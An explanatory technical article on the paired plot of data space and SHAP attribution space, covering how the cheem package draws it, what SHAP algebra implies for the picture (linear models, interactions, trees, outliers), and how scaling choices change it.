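# Attribution space and data space: what principal components of local explanations show about a fitted model

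## The two spaces and how the paired plot is made

For many models in common use, such as random forests and neural networks, nobody can tell from the parameters how the model turned a row of measurements into a prediction. *Local explanations* are a family of methods that address this by giving each predictor (each input variable of the model) a number, called its *attribution*, for how much it contributed to a single prediction. An analyst who computes attributions for every observation in a data set gets a second table with as many rows and columns as the data. The *paired plot* shows the two tables side by side, with observations positioned by their predictor values in one panel and by their attributions in the other. Analysts use it to look for odd cases and for groups of observations whose predictions the model reaches in the same way.

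### One prediction and its attribution vector

Let $f$ be the *fitted model*, the prediction function produced by training, and let $x$ be one observation with $p$ predictor values. The observation's $p$ attributions make up its *attribution vector*. Attributions can be computed in many ways, but most work on paired plots uses the *SHAP value*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, with the predictors as players and the prediction as the winnings.

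The definition needs one auxiliary quantity. For any set $S$ of predictors, let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the predictors in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others vary. With nothing held fixed, $v(\varnothing)$ is just the average prediction; with everything held fixed, $v$ equals $f(x)$. Writing $F$ for the full set of predictors, the SHAP value of predictor $j$ is

$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

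The bracket is the change in the average prediction when predictor $j$ joins the set $S$. If we reveal the predictors one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the members of $S$ come first, $j$ comes next and the rest follow. So the SHAP value is the change in the average prediction from revealing $j$, averaged over all orders.

In an invented example, a model predicts house prices, in thousands of euros, from whether a house has a garage and whether it has a garden. It predicts 100 for a house with neither, and adds 40 for a garage, 20 for a garden and a further 40 for a house with both. The data contain four houses, one of each kind, so the average prediction is 140. For the house with both, if the garage comes first, the average prediction rises by 30, from 140 to 170 (the mean of 140 and 200), and the garden then adds another 30. If the garden comes first,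 the average rises by 20, from 140 to 160, and the garage then adds 40. Averaged over the two orders, the garage's attribution is 35 and the garden's is 25. Their sum is 60, the prediction of 200 minus the average of 140.

| House | Prediction | Garage attribution | Garden attribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | −25 | −15 | −40 |
| Garage only | 140 | +25 | −25 | 0 |
| Garden only | 120 | −35 | +15 | −20 |
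| Both | 200 | +35 | +25 | +60 |

The attributions must sum to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$ because the changes within any one order form a chain from $v(\varnothing)$ to $f(x)$, and averaging over orders doesn't change their total. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that only one additive attribution method satisfies local accuracy and two further requirements. An absent predictor must get zero, and a predictor's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the predictor has the same or more influence regardless of the other predictors. The house with only a garage has an exactly average prediction because its attributions, though far from zero, cancel.

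For a linear model with independent predictors, the calculation simplifies to $\phi_j(x)=w_j(x_j-\mathrm{E}[x_j])$, the weight times the predictor's deviation from its mean. Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the starting value in this case, which is right only if every predictor has mean zero. Otherwise the starting value is the average prediction, as in the general definition.

The definition of $v(S)$ leaves open how the predictors outside $S$ should vary. *Conditional SHAP* draws them given the known values, so a large house usually has many rooms. *Marginal SHAP* draws them independently of the known values and can produce combinations that never occur in reality. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, then offer independence as a simplifying assumption for computing them. In the four houses, garage and garden are independent, so both versions give the same numbers.

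Spyrison's thesis chapter *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using the Radial tour* explains that SHAP values account for the gap between the mean response and the prediction, and do not describe the local slope of the model's surface. Introductions to the subject, including the readme of cheem, an R package for drawing paired plots, often describe local explanations as approximating a predictor's importance near one observation. That wording is misleading for SHAP values. For the house with both features, removing the garage lowers the prediction by 80, from 200 to 120, but the garage attribution is only 35.

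### Two tables, two clouds of points

The attribution vectors of all $n$ observations, stacked as rows, form an $n \times p$ table, the same size as the table of predictors. *Data space* places the $n$ observations by their $p$ predictor values, and *attribution space* places the same observations by their attribution vectors. Row 17 is the same observation in both tables, and column 3 belongs to the same predictor, but the coordinates mean different things. In data space, a coordinate might be a penguin's flipper length in millimetres; in attribution space, it is how much that flipper length raised or lowered the model's prediction for that penguin. Every column of attribution space is therefore in the unit of the model's output.

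The four houses show how distances differ between the two spaces. In data space they sit at the corners of a square, where neighbouring houses differ in one feature and are all the same distance apart. In attribution space the house with neither feature is 32 units from the house with only a garden, which is 71 units from the house with both. The second distance is larger because adding a garage to a house with a garden changes the prediction much more than adding a garden to a house without a garage.

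Real tables have more than two columns, so plotting them on paper requires choosing a two-dimensional view. The paired plot uses *principal component analysis* (PCA) for this. PCA subtracts each column's mean, then finds the direction along which the points have the largest variance. That direction is the first *principal component*. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on up to $p$ components. Each direction has $p$ coefficients, one for each column, called its *loadings*, and a point's coordinate along the direction is the point's *score*. In matrix terms, the directions are the eigenvectors of the table's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all eigenvalues gives that component's share of the total variance. The documentation of the R package nsprcomp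 points out that PCA terminology is inconsistent, and uses "principal components" for the columns of scores.

PCA on the predictors of the four houses has no unique first component, because garage and garden vary equally and independently, and any two perpendicular directions hold half of the variance each. PCA on the attributions gives a first component that holds 69 per cent of the variance, with a loading of 0.999 on the garage and 0.05 on the garden. The house with both features scores $0.999 \times 35 + 0.05 \times 25 \approx 36$ on this component. The component lies almost entirely along the garage because the garage changes this model's predictions more than the garden does.

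Two components keep all the variation when there are two predictors, but they may keep rather little when there are dozens or hundreds. Groups that differ along the fifth component can then overlap in the plot.

### Drawing the plot

Spyrison, Cook and Biecek (2022), in *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using Animated Linear Projections*, introduced cheem and its version of the paired plot, which they call the global view. The source code is public, so readers can follow the procedure exactly. One of their examples uses four body measurements for each of 333 penguins from three species.

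The analyst first fits a model, in this example a random forest (a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees) that predicts species from the measurements. The analyst then computes an attribution vector for every row. The SHAP formula for these attributions runs over all subsets of predictors, of which there are 512 for nine predictors and more than $10^{100}$ for 333. For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute the SHAP values without going through the subsets. Even so, for 5,000 footballers with nine skill ratings each, Spyrison and colleagues needed 2.5 seconds to fit the forest, 270 seconds to compute the attributions (about 98 per cent of the total) and 2.8 seconds for the PCA and summary statistics.

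A classifier that outputs a separate probability for each of three species has three attribution vectors per penguin, one for each probability, but cheem requires a single table with one column per predictor. The introductory vignette for cheem gets around this by coding the species as the integers 1, 2 and 3 before fitting, and the package later rounds the numerical prediction to the nearest integer to recover a predicted species. The forest thus appears to treat species as a quantity, with Chinstrap penguins halfway between Adélies and Gentoos only because the codes follow alphabetical order. This doesn't harm the demonstration, but it matters when interpreting distances between the three groups.

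The source code of cheem shows that the program processes the data table and the attribution table separately but in the same way. It rescales each column, finds the first two principal components and computes every observation's scores on them. Spyrison and colleagues describe the rescaling as standard deviations away from the mean, but the code calls a different function. According to *Preprocess numeric variables*, from the companion package spinifex, that function maps each column onto the interval from 0 to 1. Either method removes the columns' original differences in scale, which in the four-house example would cut the first attribution component's share of the variance from 69 to 53 per cent. If an attribution column has the same value in every row, as happens with a predictor that the model never uses, the program stops with an error and the analyst has to drop that predictor or rethink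 the model.

The program then rescales the scores too, so that both axes of each panel run from 0 to 1. A component that explains 60 per cent of the variance therefore looks as wide as one that explains 10 per cent. The labels above the panels give the actual percentages, and a careful reader checks them before interpreting a gap along the second axis.

The two scatterplots appear side by side, with data on the left and attributions on the right. *Linked brushing* connects them. When the viewer drags a box around points in one panel, the other panel highlights the same observations. Hovering over a point shows its row number and, if the model misclassified it, the predicted and true classes. A table below lists the original values of the selected observations.

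cheem adds a third panel, which plots observed against predicted values. For a numerical response, a well-fitting model puts the points near a line. For a classification the program scatters the points slightly around each combination of predicted and true class, so that the panel works as a confusion matrix (a table of which classes the model takes for which) made of individual observations. In the classification plots colour stands for the predicted class, and a red circle marks each misclassified observation. For a numerical response, cheem's *global_view* (2025) documentation lists other colourings, among them the residual (observed minus predicted value) and a measure of how unusual a row is among the predictors.

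Since version 0.3.0, cheem has accepted any table of attributions with one row per observation and one column per predictor, so the attributions need not be SHAP values and the model need not be a forest.

### Reading the two panels together

PCA runs separately on the two tables, so the horizontal axes of the two panels have no particular relation to each other. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, and flipping it mirrors the panel, so a point's move from the top left of one panel to the bottom right of the other is not meaningful by itself. The things to compare are neighbours and groups, meaning whether points that are close together on the left are still close together on the right.

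Mostly the viewer wants to know which observations get their predictions for similar reasons, and those are the ones that lie close together in attribution space. They may be close in data space as well, which is unremarkable. It is more informative when they are scattered across the data panel, since the differences between them are then probably ones that count for little in the model's predictions. The opposite pattern, two near neighbours in the data with quite different attributions, suggests that the fitted model changes sharply somewhere between them. (Or that they were never neighbours at all, and the two-dimensional view has hidden the direction in which they differ.)

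Single points can be compared in the same way. An observation that stands apart only on the left has unusual measurements, but the model reaches its prediction in much the same way as for the other observations. If an observation stands apart only on the right, its measurements are ordinary but the model reaches its prediction in an uncommon way. In a 2022 talk, *Visually exploring local explanations to understand complex machine learning models*, Cook offers the rule of thumb that an observation whose explanation differs from those of the rest of its group is likely to be misclassified, though she doesn't count how often this holds.

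Spyrison and colleagues write that comparing the spaces is interesting, but that the main purpose of cheem's view is to help the analyst pick observations for closer study. They recommend choosing a badly predicted observation and a well predicted one with similar predictor values. The analyst then examines the pair with a *radial tour*, an animation of projections in which one chosen predictor's contribution goes up or down.

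### Where the idea came from

*Visualizing statistical models* (Wickham, Cook and Hofmann, 2015), which Dianne Cook co-wrote before the cheem paper, distinguishes two ways of showing a model and its data in one picture. The usual way shows the data in the model's space. The model generates a low-dimensional summary, and the observations appear there as points, as in a plot of predicted against observed values. The other way shows the model in the data's space. For a classifier, this could mean sampling thousands of points throughout the range of the predictors, classifying each one and drawing the regions that belong to each class.

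Wickham and colleagues think it is useful to show both the data in the model's space and the model in the data's space, but consider the second especially helpful for criticising a model. By their definitions, the attribution panel shows the data in the model's space. A fitted model gives predictions even in regions where nobody has collected data, and a picture of the prediction surface can include those regions, whereas the attribution panel shows only one point per observation. The data panel next to it helps the viewer see where the observations are, but shows nothing of the model beyond the colour of the points.

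The idea of treating attributions as coordinates came from machine learning. Lundberg and co-workers wrote about "supervised clustering", meaning clustering observations by their SHAP values, in 2018. A year later Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, a preprint whose journal version followed in 2020, introduced the term "local explanation embeddings" for observations placed in an "explanation space". They had two complaints about ordinary clustering. Distances between rows mix incompatible units, such as kilograms of body weight with years of age, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes predictors that bear on the outcome of interest from those that do not. Attributions deal with both, since they share the unit of the model's output and stay near zero for predictors that hardly affect it. (Rescaling the columns, as cheem does, gives part of this advantage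 away again.)

Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated the method on 10,745 clinic visits by 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease. A model with 333 predictors estimated whether each patient would reach end-stage disease within four years, and they plotted the first two principal components of its SHAP values. They coloured the points by predicted risk and then by the attributions of two laboratory measurements, blood creatinine and the ratio of protein to creatinine in urine. They interpreted the two components as corresponding to two main categories of risk factor, which they said doctors should measure in parallel. They also made a PCA plot of the raw predictors and found it far less interpretable. Both halves of the paired plot therefore existed by 2019, although the second was in the supplement and they compared the two by eye.

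The same preprint presented the fast exact algorithm for trees, which mattered as much as the new term because a plot of attribution space needs thousands of attribution vectors, one for each observation. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain the kidney predictions alone.

In *Clusters in Explanation Space*, Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019) put the two views into a single figure. They were looking for subtypes of disease, and credited the 2018 work with the idea of clustering explanations. The top row of their figure shows the first two principal components of the raw data, and the bottom row shows those of the explanations, for four data sets ranging from synthetic points to gene activity in tumours. Each column is a paired plot, but a reader cannot follow a single patient from one row to the other. The cheem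 viewer added a link between the two views, along with the panel of observed and predicted values. Spyrison and colleagues published the journal version of their paper in *Computational Statistics* in 2025.

Most people who compute SHAP values do so in Python, where the SHAP library can draw the attribution-space panel. According to its documentation, the library's embedding plot reduces the table of SHAP values to two dimensions, using PCA by default. Users can supply a different two-dimensional layout, and can colour the points by one predictor or by the sum of each observation's SHAP values, which is the model's output minus its expected value. The function takes no table of predictor values, so anyone who wants the data-space panel has to draw it separately and match the rows by hand.

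## What the algebra of attributions implies for the picture

For a few simple models, the position of every observation in attribution space can be worked out by hand. These cases are useful because the analyst knows the model's whole rule and can compare it with the pattern in the plot. The attributions below are marginal SHAP values, and their formulas come from published work, named where each appears. The steps from those formulas to positions in the plot (the variance bound, the coinciding corners, the outlier examples) have no other source, but a reader can check them with a few lines of algebra.

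### Linear and additive models

For a linear model, $f(x)=b_0+\sum_j b_jx_j$, the attribution is, as before, the coefficient times the predictor's deviation from its average $\mu_j$:

$$\phi_j(x)=b_j(x_j-\mu_j).$$

Lundberg and Lee assume independent predictors here. Marginal SHAP doesn't need that assumption, because revealing predictor $j$ replaces its average with its actual value, which changes the average prediction by the same amount whichever other predictors are known.

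For a linear model, attribution space is data space moved to the origin and then stretched or shrunk along each axis. A negative coefficient also mirrors the axis, and a coefficient of zero flattens it. Stretching can make a gap between two groups more or less prominent, but it can't open a gap where the data had none. Rescaling the columns afterwards, as cheem does, cancels the coefficients. If the linear model uses every predictor, cheem's two panels therefore show the same picture, apart from possible mirroring. Any other difference between them must come from non-linearity in the model.

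An additive model replaces each straight line with a curve, $f(x)=c+\sum_j g_j(x_j)$. The same argument gives

$$\phi_j(x)=g_j(x_j)-\mathrm{E}[g_j(X_j)],$$

so each axis is bent by itself, without regard to the others. That is already enough to produce clusters. Suppose a model adds 30 to the predicted price of a flat if it is larger than 60 square metres, and ignores its size otherwise. Flats spread evenly between 30 and 90 square metres then fall into two tight clumps, at −15 and +15. A second threshold on another predictor can make it four clumps. The data have no groups at all, and one formula covers every flat.

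Bending can also merge observations. If very low and very high blood pressure raise a predicted risk by the same amount, patients at the two extremes have the same coordinate on the blood pressure attribution axis.

In an additive model, two observations with the same value of a predictor always have the same attribution for it. If the attributions differ, the model must contain an interaction. Lundberg and colleagues found such differences in their model of mortality in the general US population, where a systolic blood pressure reading of 180 raised the predicted risk more for people whose high blood pressure began early in life. A linear model can't produce this pattern because, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out, its attribution for one predictor doesn't depend on the values of the others.

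### Interactions put opposite observations in one place

Any model can be written as a constant, plus a main effect for each predictor, plus a term for each pair, each triple and so on. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, choose the terms in such a way that the marginal SHAP value of predictor $k$ becomes

$$\phi_k(x)=m_k(x_k)+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne k}m_{kj}(x_k,x_j)+\dots+\tfrac1p\,m_{1\dots p}(x).$$

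Each interaction term is thus split equally among its predictors. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, find the same division for independent predictors using functional ANOVA, a classical method of splitting a function into main effects and interactions. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) restates it in game-theoretic terms, with each coalition of players sharing its surplus equally.

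In the earlier example of four houses, the garage has a main effect of ±30, the garden has one of ±20, and their interaction term of ±10 is split equally between them. The house with both features therefore has attributions of 30 + 5 = 35 for the garage and 20 + 5 = 25 for the garden.

Now take a model that is nothing but an interaction, $f(x)=x_1x_2$, with independent predictors that average zero. With neither predictor known, the average prediction is 0. With only $x_1$ known it is $x_1\mathrm{E}[X_2]$, which is also 0, and the same goes for $x_2$. With both known it is $x_1x_2$. Whichever predictor comes second gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives

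$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12x_1x_2.$$

A two-dimensional cloud of data has collapsed onto a line. The four corners (±1, ±1) of a square land on just two points. The corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both go to (½, ½), and the other two both go to (−½, −½). More generally, an observation always coincides with the one that has the opposite value on both predictors. (Correlation between the predictors doesn't help. It subtracts the same constant from every attribution, and the points coincide as before.)

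An analyst could say that the predictions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are high for the same reason, because the signs agree in both cases, or equally that they are high for different reasons, because both values are high in one case and both are low in the other. The analyst can't use attribution space to choose between these descriptions, and a single tight cluster there may contain observations from opposite ends of the data.

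Main effects separate the attribution vectors of the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With $f(x)=x_1x_2+c\,(x_1+x_2)$ and positive $c$, these vectors are $2\sqrt2\,c$ apart, so their distance depends on the strength of the main effects and not on the interaction. The simulation with two routes to one class in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) contains such main effects.

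The attributions also depend on the average of the background data. If both predictors average 1 instead of 0, the same function $x_1x_2$ gives $\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-1)(x_2+1)$, with the indices swapped for $\phi_2$. The four corners one unit from the new average in each predictor now map to four different points.

An attribution of zero can also have more than one meaning. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright give the example $f(x)=x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, where both predictors have mean zero and variance one and their correlation is 0.3. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=-0.7$, the first predictor has a main effect of 0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4, so its attribution is zero. Yet setting $x_1$ to 0 would raise the prediction from −1.1 to −0.7. When an observation is at zero on an axis of attribution space, its prediction may still depend on the corresponding predictor.

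Hiabu and colleagues found a less contrived case in a model of bicycle rentals. Whether it was a working day had no main effect on the predicted number, but it interacted strongly with the hour. On working days, the model predicted more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. The attributions for "working day" therefore consist entirely of shares in interactions, and the matching shares are in the column for the hour. Hiabu and colleagues argue that local explanations can't be interpreted meaningfully when predictors are correlated unless they list every interaction separately. That seems too strong for a plot meant to suggest cases for closer study, but it is a fair warning against treating a point's position in the plot as the reason for its prediction. Lundberg and colleagues partly remedy the problem by computing a table of main effects and pairwise interactions for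 each observation. For 79 predictors, that means 3,160 distinct numbers per person instead of 79.

### What the sum rule fixes in advance

An observation's attributions add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. In attribution space, adding up coordinates amounts to measuring position along the direction (1, …, 1). After scaling that direction to length one, the position along it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_{j}\phi_j(x)=\frac{f(x)-\mathrm{E}[f(X)]}{\sqrt p}.$$

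The prediction can therefore always be read from attribution space, whether the model is good or bad. If a classifier assigns a class according to whether $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold, a flat boundary at right angles to this direction separates the two predicted classes perfectly, even if the classifier was trained on randomly shuffled labels. When an analyst colours the attribution panel by predicted class and the colours separate, the algebra already explains the separation, so it is not evidence that the model has found anything real. Whether there is also a *gap* between the colours depends on how many predictions fall near the threshold.

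In the penguin example, with species coded as 1, 2 and 3, the boundaries are at predictions of 1.5 and 2.5. With four measurements, these boundaries are half a unit apart in unscaled attribution space. The predicted Chinstraps lie in the slab between them only because of the coding.

Nearby points must also have similar predictions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\sqrt p\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert.$$

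Lundberg and colleagues clustered the attribution vectors of their mortality model and obtained groups of people with similar risk "for similar reasons". Similar attributions necessarily give similar predicted risk. But two people with equal predictions can have very different attributions, so attribution space can show differences between them that a list of predictions can't.

None of this guarantees that the prediction will be visible in the first two principal components. The first component has the largest variance of any direction, so its variance is at least as large as the variance along (1, …, 1):

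$$\lambda_1\ge\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}{p}.$$

This holds for attributions whose columns have not been rescaled. The pure interaction above meets the bound exactly because all its points lie along the sum direction. But the bound only sets a minimum for how spread out the picture is. Even when it holds, the first component sometimes doesn't line up with the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts a household's savings as income minus spending, where income and spending each have variance one and their correlation is 0.9. Rich households have a large positive attribution for income and a large negative attribution for spending, and poor households have the reverse. The variance of the attributions is 1.9 along the line from rich to poor and 0.1 along the sum direction. The latter is half the variance of the predictions, as the formula gives. The first component is the line from rich to poor.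 It accounts for 95 per cent of the variance but is uncorrelated with predicted savings, so it puts a rich household and a poor one at opposite ends even if the model predicts the same savings for both.

With many predictors the floor can be very low. Lin and Fukuyama trained a neural network on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and it classified 98 per cent of 5,000 test images correctly. They reduced the images' SHAP values to two dimensions with UMAP, a non-linear method designed to keep near neighbours together. Only the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9 formed clusters of their own, while the other six merged. The sum rule still divides the predicted digits perfectly in the full attribution space, with one attribution per pixel and class, but the two-dimensional picture did not preserve this division. Lin and Fukuyama's explanation is that the same stroke covers different pixels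 in different images, so images of one digit can have quite different attribution vectors.

### Contribution and slope

A linear model multiplies every observation's measurements by the same coefficients, but its points still spread out in attribution space because the measurements differ. If the data contain small and large penguins, the attributions for body mass will also form two groups. Separate clusters in attribution space may therefore come from the same calculation applied to different inputs.

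An attribution measures a contribution, which in a linear model is the slope times the distance from the average. Suppose a model predicts monthly rent at 10 euros per square metre, for flats that average 70 square metres. A flat of 70 square metres gets an attribution of zero for size, and one of 120 gets 500 euros. The zero means that the flat is of average size, but size still affects its rent, since an extra square metre would add 10 euros to the prediction for either flat. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) draws a related distinction for linear models between the coefficient as a global attribution and the coefficient times the predictor's value as a local one.

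An analyst who wants to know whether the model applies the same rule everywhere could plot slopes instead. The *gradient* of $f$ at an observation is the vector of its slopes, one for each predictor. For a linear model the gradient is $(b_1,\dots,b_p)$ at every observation, so all the observations plot at a single point. For an additive model each coordinate is the slope of one predictor's curve. For the pure interaction the gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$, which places the corners of the square as follows.

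| Observation | Prediction | Attribution vector | Gradient vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (½, ½) | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−½, −½) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (−½, −½) | (1, −1) |

The gradients separate all four corners, which the attributions merge in pairs. For the linear model, the gradient is the same at every point, so it can't separate points that the attributions keep apart. Gradients also depend on the units of the predictors, and for a model made of decision trees they are zero almost everywhere, since the prediction is constant between thresholds.

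There is also a standard way to summarise many gradients, the average outer product

$$C=\mathrm{E}\bigl[\nabla f(X)\,\nabla f(X)^{\top}\bigr].$$

The leading eigenvectors of $C$ are the directions in data space along which the prediction changes most on average, and they span what engineers call an *active subspace*. For a linear model, $C$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue whose eigenvector points along the coefficients, so the method finds the one combination of predictors that the model uses. For $x_1x_2$ with independent predictors of mean zero and variance one, $C$ is the identity matrix, so no direction stands out. The calculation resembles PCA but doesn't subtract the mean; PCA would find no variance among the gradients of a linear model. The resulting directions also belong to data space, whereas the components in the attribution panel are combinations of contributions.

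A gradient depends only on the model's behaviour close to the observation, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes, while a SHAP value depends on a much larger part of the space. With marginal SHAP, this can include regions without data. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every observation, and compare the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$. All three give identical predictions on the data, but the points for the first lie on the horizontal axis of attribution space, those for the second on the vertical axis and those for the third on the diagonal. A proof in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* similarly changes a function only in regions without data, which changes its SHAP values but not its predictions on the data.

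PCA then hides the difference again, except in the loadings, which show which predictor the model used. Each of the three clouds is a straight line, so its first component has all the variance, and the observations lie along it in the same order with the same relative spacing, though possibly mirrored.

### A single tree gives finitely many points

A decision tree tests one predictor after another against fixed thresholds and gives the same prediction to every observation that ends in the same leaf. Filom, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove that the tree's marginal SHAP values are also piecewise constant. The thresholds cut the range of each predictor into intervals, which form a grid of rectangular cells. Observations in the same cell have the same attribution vector, because replacing the same predictors with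 another observation's values leads to the same test results for each of them. A tree with three thresholds on one predictor and two on another has 4 × 3 = 12 cells, so its attribution space has at most 12 distinct points, however many rows the data have.

A tree does not always give exactly one point for each leaf. Take a tree with three leaves that first tests whether $x_1$ is positive and, only if it is, tests whether $x_2$ is positive. It predicts 4 if both are positive and 0 otherwise. If the predictors are independent and each is positive half the time, the average prediction is 1, and the attribution vectors are as follows.

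| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Leaf | Prediction | Attribution vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | A | 0 | (−½, −½) |
| negative | positive | A | 0 | (−3/2, ½) |
| positive | negative | B | 0 | (½, −3/2) |
| positive | positive | C | 4 | (3/2, 3/2) |

Leaf A produces two points, even though the tree never tests $x_2$ on the path to it. The SHAP calculation also includes the case where $x_1$ is unknown, and in that case $x_2$ matters. So observations can take the same path through a model and still lie apart in attribution space. This does not happen in an *oblivious* tree, which applies the same test at every node of a given level. Filom and colleagues show that the leaves of such a tree are the same as the grid cells, and that each leaf has a single attribution vector.

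Random forests and boosted trees average or add up many trees, and their attributions combine in the same way. The number of possible points is still finite, but it soon becomes too large to be a practical limit. The kidney model of Lundberg and colleagues had 2,300 trees with a maximum depth of 5, which allows up to 71,300 splits for 10,745 visits, so nearly every visit could have its own point. Some of the clumping may remain, since observations on the same side of the most influential thresholds will have similar attributions.

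Lin and Fukuyama's comparison of three models on data from an Alzheimer's study fits this account. A single decision tree, a boosted ensemble of trees and a neural network predicted whether people had normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease, and all three were right for 91 to 93 per cent of their test cases. The single tree's SHAP values clustered by leaf, while the ensemble's formed many subgroups within each diagnosis. The network's SHAP values showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease, with the cognitively normal people in a separate cluster.

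The comparison is imperfect because the network used only the 737 of 2,422 people who had no missing values, and because UMAP, which drew the pictures, can split continuous data into false clusters. Still, the theory gives good reason to think the number of clusters depends partly on the kind of model. An analyst who finds subgroups in a tree model's attributions should check whether the subgroups' borders coincide with a few thresholds.

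### Outliers in one panel only

An observation can be far from the rest in data space but ordinary in attribution space for several reasons. The simplest is that the model does not use the predictor whose value is unusual. Filom and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP gives such a predictor an attribution of zero for every observation, though conditional SHAP may not. So with marginal SHAP, a penguin with an absurd value in a column the model never uses is an outlier only in data space.

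Another reason is saturation, where the model uses the predictor but its effect has levelled off. If the highest threshold for the number of rooms in a tree-based model of house prices is 8, a house with 40 rooms, or one recorded as having 400 because of a typing error, gets the same attributions as an otherwise identical house with 9. Tree models saturate beyond the outermost thresholds of every predictor, so the attribution panel is a poor place to look for extreme data errors. In a linear model, by contrast, an extreme value of a predictor with a non-zero coefficient always gives an extreme contribution.

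Interactions can also keep an extreme predictor value from showing up in attribution space. If $f(x)=x_1x_2$ and both predictors average zero, an observation at $x_1=100$ and $x_2=0$ has zero attribution for each predictor, so it lies at the origin.

The opposite case is an observation with ordinary feature values but unusual attributions. For example, a model's only rule might be to add 40 points to a patient's risk score if the patient is under forty *and* has high blood pressure. Thirty per cent of patients are under forty, 20 per cent have high blood pressure, and 1 per cent meet both conditions. The marginal SHAP formula gives these results.

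| Patient | Share | Attribution for age | Attribution for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Under forty only | 29% | 3.8 | −4.2 |
| High blood pressure only | 19% | −6.2 | 5.8 |
| Both | 1% | 17.8 | 21.8 |

The patients in the last row are far from the others in attribution space. Each of their two values is common in the data, and only the combination is rare. If the table has a dozen other measurements, these patients will probably be in the middle of a plot of the first two components of data space.

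Overfitting can look the same. Suppose a model adds 50 to the predicted price of flats between 69.5 and 70.5 square metres because one flat in the training data was expensive. If 1 flat in 100 falls in that interval, it has an attribution of 49.5 for size while the other 99 have −0.5. The flat is ordinary, and its neighbours at 69 and 71 square metres are in the main cluster. The young patients with high blood pressure may be at real medical risk, while the bump at 70 square metres almost certainly doesn't reflect a real difference in price. In both cases the geometry shows only that the model does something rare for an observation, and the analyst has to find out whether the model is right.

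### Why errors need observed outcomes

Once a model has been fitted, an observation's attribution vector depends on the model, the observation's predictor values and the background data used for the averages. It doesn't depend on the observation's actual outcome, so replacing every outcome in the table with a random number after the fit wouldn't move any point in the attribution panel. Two patients with identical measurements have identical attribution vectors, even if one recovered and the other died, making the same prediction right for only one of them.

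This is why Spyrison and colleagues need the third panel and the red circles to show where the model went wrong. Errors may still cluster in particular regions of attribution space, for instance near the boundary between two predicted classes or among observations with rare attributions. But this has to be checked for each model, using the outcomes.

Lundberg and colleagues bring outcomes into the attributions by explaining the model's loss instead of its prediction. The loss measures the error for one observation, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and its attributions show which predictors made that error larger or smaller. To test this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not detectable in the model's overall error over time, but the loss attributions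 for one of the rooms changed clearly when it began. The method also exposed a real fault, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records that had affected the predictor for general anaesthesia. Their plots show one predictor at a time, but loss attributions also form a table with one row per observation and one column per predictor, so PCA would work on them in the same way. The resulting panel would group observations by the sources of their errors, but an analyst could draw it only for cases with known outcomes.

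## How scaling, attribution method and projection change the picture

Two analysts with the same data and the same fitted model can draw quite different attribution panels, because each has to choose how to scale the columns, how absent predictors should vary, which model output to explain, which rows to explain and how to reduce the attributions to two dimensions. Software defaults often make these choices without the analyst noticing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, traces many disagreements between attribution methods to such mathematical choices, including the value function (the $v(S)$ in the SHAP formula) and the baseline against which contributions are measured.

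### Rescaling the columns

The cheem package rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, which cancels the coefficients of a linear model. If the model uses every predictor, any difference between the two panels other than mirroring therefore means that the model contains a curved effect or an interaction. The analyst can tell which by plotting one predictor's attributions against its values. An additive model gives a single curve, while an interaction spreads the points vertically.

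The drawback of this test is that rescaling makes a barely used predictor count as much as a decisive one. Suppose a model predicts prices in thousands of euros, and the attributions of two predictors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Without rescaling, the variances are 100 and 0.01, so the first component accounts for 99.99 per cent of the total and the points in the panel lie almost on a line. If we divide each predictor's attributions by their standard deviation, both variances become 1 and each component accounts for 50 per cent. The points then form a broad cloud in which the same distance represents 10,000 euros in one direction and 100 euros in the other.

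Random forests make this worse. They consider only a random subset of the predictors at each split, so they sometimes split on a useless one. Its attributions are small and mostly noise, but rescaling gives them the same range as any other predictor's.

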